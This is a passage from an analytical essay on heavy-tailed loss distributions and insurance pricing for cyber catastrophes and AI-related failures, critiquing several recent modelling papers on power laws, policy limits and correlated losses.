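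∫ ½x^(−1/2) dx / (1 − 1/√H) = (√H − 1) / (1 − 1/√H) = √H,

where the integral runs from 1 to H. A cap of one million gives an expected loss of 1,000, and a cap of 100 million gives 10,000. Since the premium has to cover the expected loss, an insurer who can't tell these caps apart can't set the premium to within a factor of ten.

Past claims are little help. With the higher cap, 90% of the expected loss comes from losses above one million, but only about one loss in 1,100 is that large. A record of 500 losses has a 64% chance of including no loss that large.

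The cap matters much less when the tail is thinner:

| Tail exponent (α) | Mean with a cap of 1 million | Mean with a cap of 100 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.74 | 100 | 339 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

An insurer can therefore ignore the cap if α is well above 1, but estimates for data breaches, wars and epidemics are mostly below 1. The 0.74 in the table comes from a study of cyber insurance claims.

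### A power law for cyber catastrophes

A cyber catastrophe is a single event, such as a faulty software update, that causes very large losses across many organisations. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer has listed 24 that occurred over a 30-year period, each with an economic loss of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, which is too few to fit a tail. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds smaller events of the same kind, called kittens.

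The researchers started from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used a language model to separate one-off losses from claims that shared a cause with others, and to identify the shared cause. This yielded more than 150 small events with at least two victims each, linked to over 5,000 claims. The claims also covered four of Johansmeyer's catastrophes. When the researchers checked 300 of the claims the model had assigned to shared events, they found four mistakes.

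Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible or above its limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event by the number of organisations that made a claim. They gave more weight to years in which they had fewer claims to analyse. The best-fitting power law had α = 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer. The power law was plausible under a standard test (p = 0.52).

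They also tried a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff, which both fitted slightly but not significantly better than the plain power law. The cutoff version multiplies the density by e^(−λx), which makes very large events extremely rare but sets no maximum. The other two distributions have no maximum either, so the comparison could not have found one. The choice still affects the premium, because the mean is infinite under the plain power law and finite under the other two. Henderson and colleagues kept the plain power law because they wanted to explore the worst case.

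They then extrapolated from the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, which had the most victims in their data:

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss if MOVEit cost $2 billion | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474 years | 1,904 years |

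Their main estimate is a loss of $100 billion to $250 billion roughly every 206 years. They consider this catastrophic but manageable, because two natural disasters in the last 20 years each cost more than $200 billion. The $200 billion figure they call an upper bound is a level to expect over a long period, like a 200-year flood. Under the same power law, a $2 trillion loss is only about 5.5 times rarer than a $200 billion loss.

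Insurers need the annual chance of a huge event, which the 206-year figure also understates. Henderson and colleagues fitted the power law to 10,000 resampled versions of their data and averaged the return periods, which gives most weight to the versions where a huge event is rarest. Averaging this way always makes the annual chance look lower than it is. For example, if two equally plausible fits give return periods of 50 and 362 years, the average return period is 206 years, but the average annual chance is about one in 88.

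### Whether small and large events share one distribution

The extrapolation works only if catastrophes are larger versions of the small events. Four catastrophes are too few to test that assumption well. If the shared power law predicted four, any count from one to eight would have been unsurprising.

The table fits the longer historical record less well. It implies that an event ten times the size of MOVEit should happen about once in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list contains nine events that large since 1998, and the chance of seeing nine or more when only one is expected is about one in a million. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, and that if MOVEit cost more, far fewer events would be ten times as large. This is a reasonable explanation, but it implies that the tail changed after 2004. If it changes back,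 catastrophes will be more frequent than the table implies.

Counting victims adds another assumption. Three of the four catastrophes had the most victims, but the fourth, an attack on the car-dealer software company CDK Global, ranked only seventh. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to the number of victims raised to a power b. The power law for victims then becomes a power law for dollars with exponent 0.74/b:

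| b | Tail exponent for dollars | Loss with 100 times MOVEit's victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.06 | $50 billion |
| 1 | 0.74 | $200 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | $2 trillion |

The first row has a finite mean even without a cap. A value of b below 1 is plausible if people react as an attack spreads. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that heard about it switched off their computers to avoid infection. A value above 1 is plausible if a widespread outage also stops the suppliers that victims need to recover.

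Other data suggest that counts can be a poor guide to losses. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, studied 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, of which only 4,667 had a known loss. They found no clear relationship between the loss and the number of records affected. Because they counted records rather than organisations, this doesn't refute Henderson and colleagues' method, but it is a reason to check that method against known losses.

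Shevchenko and colleagues also found that losses varied greatly by kind of event. Cyber extortion cost $0.5 million on average, while the 11 breaches and identity thefts that targeted large numbers of companies or people cost an average of $469 million. The largest 0.5% of all losses added up to about as much as the other 99.5%. Henderson and colleagues avoid some of this mixing of event types by leaving out events with a single victim, but a ransomware group and a faulty update can both hit many companies, and their losses may have different tails.

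Even the cost of a well-known event can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Johansmeyer lists the loss as $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates in the tens of billions for the United States alone. The airline Delta put its own loss at $500 million, a disputed figure that appears in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). If the estimated cost of MOVEit were ten times too low, the loss expected once every 206 years would be $2 trillion.

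### Models that choose a tail for AI losses

AI modellers have even fewer losses to fit, so some borrow a distribution from a similar technology. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse that replaces its older robots with AI-controlled ones. The model draws each outcome from the older robots' distribution, except that with a small probability ε it draws from a GPD with positive ξ, which represents rare failures that only AI would cause. Experts choose the initial ε and ξ, which are revised once there are enough data.

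The positive ξ removes any upper limit on losses, however small ε is. It can also account for most of the premium. Suppose ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average, and one failure in 1,000 comes from a GPD with a scale of $1 million. The GPD's mean is $1 million/(1 − ξ), so it adds $2,000 to the expected loss per failure if ξ = 0.5 and $10,000 if ξ = 0.9. If ξ is 1 or more, the expected loss is infinite. A record of 1,000 failures would contain only about one from the GPD, so it would take a long time to collect enough data to check the experts' choice.

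The same paper's second method starts with a Weibull distribution from the older system and refits it as AI data arrive. Despite its name, this distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain and has no upper limit. If it fits badly, the paper suggests replacements with heavier tails, so neither method allows for a finite upper limit.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a heavy tail from how a failure happens. The model has a control parameter s, such as the computing power given to an AI system or the intensity of attacks on it, which varies at random. Below a critical value c, there is no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a dangerous state. In one version the loss is proportional to (s − c)^q, so with a suitable choice of units

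P(loss > y) = P(s > c + y^(1/q)).

The tail of s determines the tail of the loss. If s follows a power law without a limit, so does the loss. If s has an exponential tail, the loss belongs to the Gumbel domain. If s has a maximum, so does the loss. Perrier obtains a GPD with positive ξ by assuming that s can be arbitrarily large. But the world's computing power is limited at any given time, so if s measures computing power, the model implies a ceiling on losses.

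In another version, the jump grows without limit as s approaches c from above, and the losses then follow a power law even if s has a maximum. The paper's main theorem mixes the two versions. It requires the distance s − c needed for a loss above y to shrink to zero as y grows, but in its formula for the tail that distance increases. In both versions, the losses are unlimited only because the model allows either the parameter or the jump to grow without limit.

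Xu and colleagues assume that losses follow a lognormal distribution, which has a milder tail, with no upper limit but a finite mean. They price insurance for AI agents one task at a time, using the customer's assets and a log of what the agent did. The average loss is $501,000 for a failed financial task and $24,300 for a failed coding task. They compared the size of these losses with 31 public cases, mostly from outside AI. The largest was the 2024 cyberattack on the US payment processor Change Healthcare, at $2.3 billion.

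The public cases have little influence on the tail. Xu and colleagues use them only to check that the scale is plausible. The cases include Knight Capital's $460 million trading loss, but under the chosen distribution only about one failed financial task in 17 million would cost that much. The chance that a failed coding task costs $500 million, Delta's figure for the CrowdStrike outage, is about one in 10²⁵. Xu and colleagues warn that the results aren't final insurance rates, and most of their simulated tasks put far less at risk than Knight's trading system did. Still, an insurer who wanted to cover systems like Knight's would need to assume a different tail.

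Even this tail was hard to insure. The premium formula adds a share of the average of the worst 5% of losses. When that share was 30%, premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of the simulated portfolios. Adding the full average raised this to 80%, but fewer customers would buy at that price.

One of their theorems does assume that every claim lies between zero and a known maximum, B. Under that assumption, it gives a number of tasks sufficient to show that the agent's logs improve pricing. Other things equal, this number is proportional to B⁴, so doubling B multiplies it by 16. A policy limit can serve as B because the theorem concerns claims rather than total harm.

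### Rising severity and correlated losses

Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. They caution that the data are noisy. They also argue that individual losses are getting larger. They cite a lawsuit by the solar company Wolf River Electric, which alleges that false statements in Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and they expect some wrongful death cases to settle for similar amounts. If they are right, an insurer who looked only at the rate of incidents per use would lower its premiums while the tail was getting heavier.

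A larger concern is that many policyholders could have losses at once. Trout and colleagues point out that three companies provide most foundation models and three supply about 60% of cloud computing. A court ruling that expands liability could raise losses for every developer, and AI agents that react to one another could spread a failure between companies. They also note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another model provider, which gives some protection.

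Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't remove this risk. Suppose claims average $1,000 per customer in a normal year, but a faulty model update, with a 1% chance each year, raises the average to $50,000. As the number of customers grows, individual good and bad luck averages out, but the shared shock remains. The standard deviation of the average claim approaches

√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($50,000 − $1,000) ≈ $4,900

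and never falls below it. With a million customers, a year with a faulty update costs $50 billion, although no single customer has an extreme loss. An analyst who studied the tail of individual claims would miss this.

Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently protect themselves by excluding failures at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. They think private insurers could hardly cover AI catastrophes above about $50 billion, so they suggest layers of coverage like those for US nuclear accidents. There, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The insurers and operators then know the most they can owe without estimating the worst possible accident.

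Trout and colleagues also give an example of insurers who did well with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections. This is a good reason to inspect AI systems too, but the insurers were estimating how often accidents happen, which is easier to check than how bad the worst one could be.

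### What a policy limit caps

If a policy has a deductible D and a limit C, a loss of S leads to a payment of

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

The limit caps the insurer's payment but not the harm, which changes the calculation for the power law with α = 0.5. If the harm has no limit, the insurer pays at most H, and there is no deductible, the average payment is 2√H − 1. For H of one million, that is 1,999, about twice the expected loss of 1,000 when the harm itself stops at one million. The average payment is higher because losses above H still happen, and the insurer pays the full H for each one.

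An insurer can calculate its average payment under a policy limit without knowing whether the harm has a maximum, which is a strong practical argument for such limits. But someone else bears the harm above the limit. If losses cannot exceed 100 million, they average 10,000, and a policy with a limit of one million pays about 1,900 of that.

The gap between losses and insurance payments can be large for ordinary losses too. Xu and colleagues' default terms give a customer with $250,000 of assets at risk a $2,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. If losses from that customer's failed financial tasks follow the paper's lognormal distribution, 44% of them reach the limit. The average payment is about $131,000, compared with an average loss of $501,000, before any reduction for shared costs or uncertain causes.

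A legal cap on liability has the same effect. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers' contracts often exclude indirect losses, which leaves customers to bear them. Harm can also spread to people who have no contract with anyone involved. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion from deaths and destroyed property. They attribute much of the rest to fear, which changed how people travelled and spent.

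Policy limits also distort the data. Henderson and colleagues report that the data breaches at Marriott and Capital One probably used up the companies' insurance cover of $350 million and $400 million. In a file of insurance payments, those amounts would appear as the losses, even if the companies lost more. If an analyst treated such censored claims as exact, the estimated maximum could be just the highest policy limit in the file.

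Statisticians can partly correct for this. In the likelihood, a loss below the limit contributes its probability density, and a loss at the limit contributes the probability of exceeding it. For a power law that starts at 1, the estimate of α is then the number of losses below the limit divided by the sum of the logarithms of all the recorded losses. If α is 0.5 and the limit is 100, about 100 of 1,000 losses will reach the limit. The sum of the logarithms will be near 1,800, so the estimate will be about 900/1,800, or 0.5. Treating the losses at the limit as exact would give about 1,000/1,800, or 0.56.

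The correction can't recover the size of losses above the limit. The file would look the same whether the 100 largest losses all stopped at 200 or ran into the millions. Policies with higher limits reveal more of the tail, but the companies that buy them may face different risks. It would be better to record the policyholder's whole loss as well as the payment. Trout and colleagues include estimated losses among the fields for a shared incident database, but a company has less reason to carefully measure losses that nobody will reimburse.
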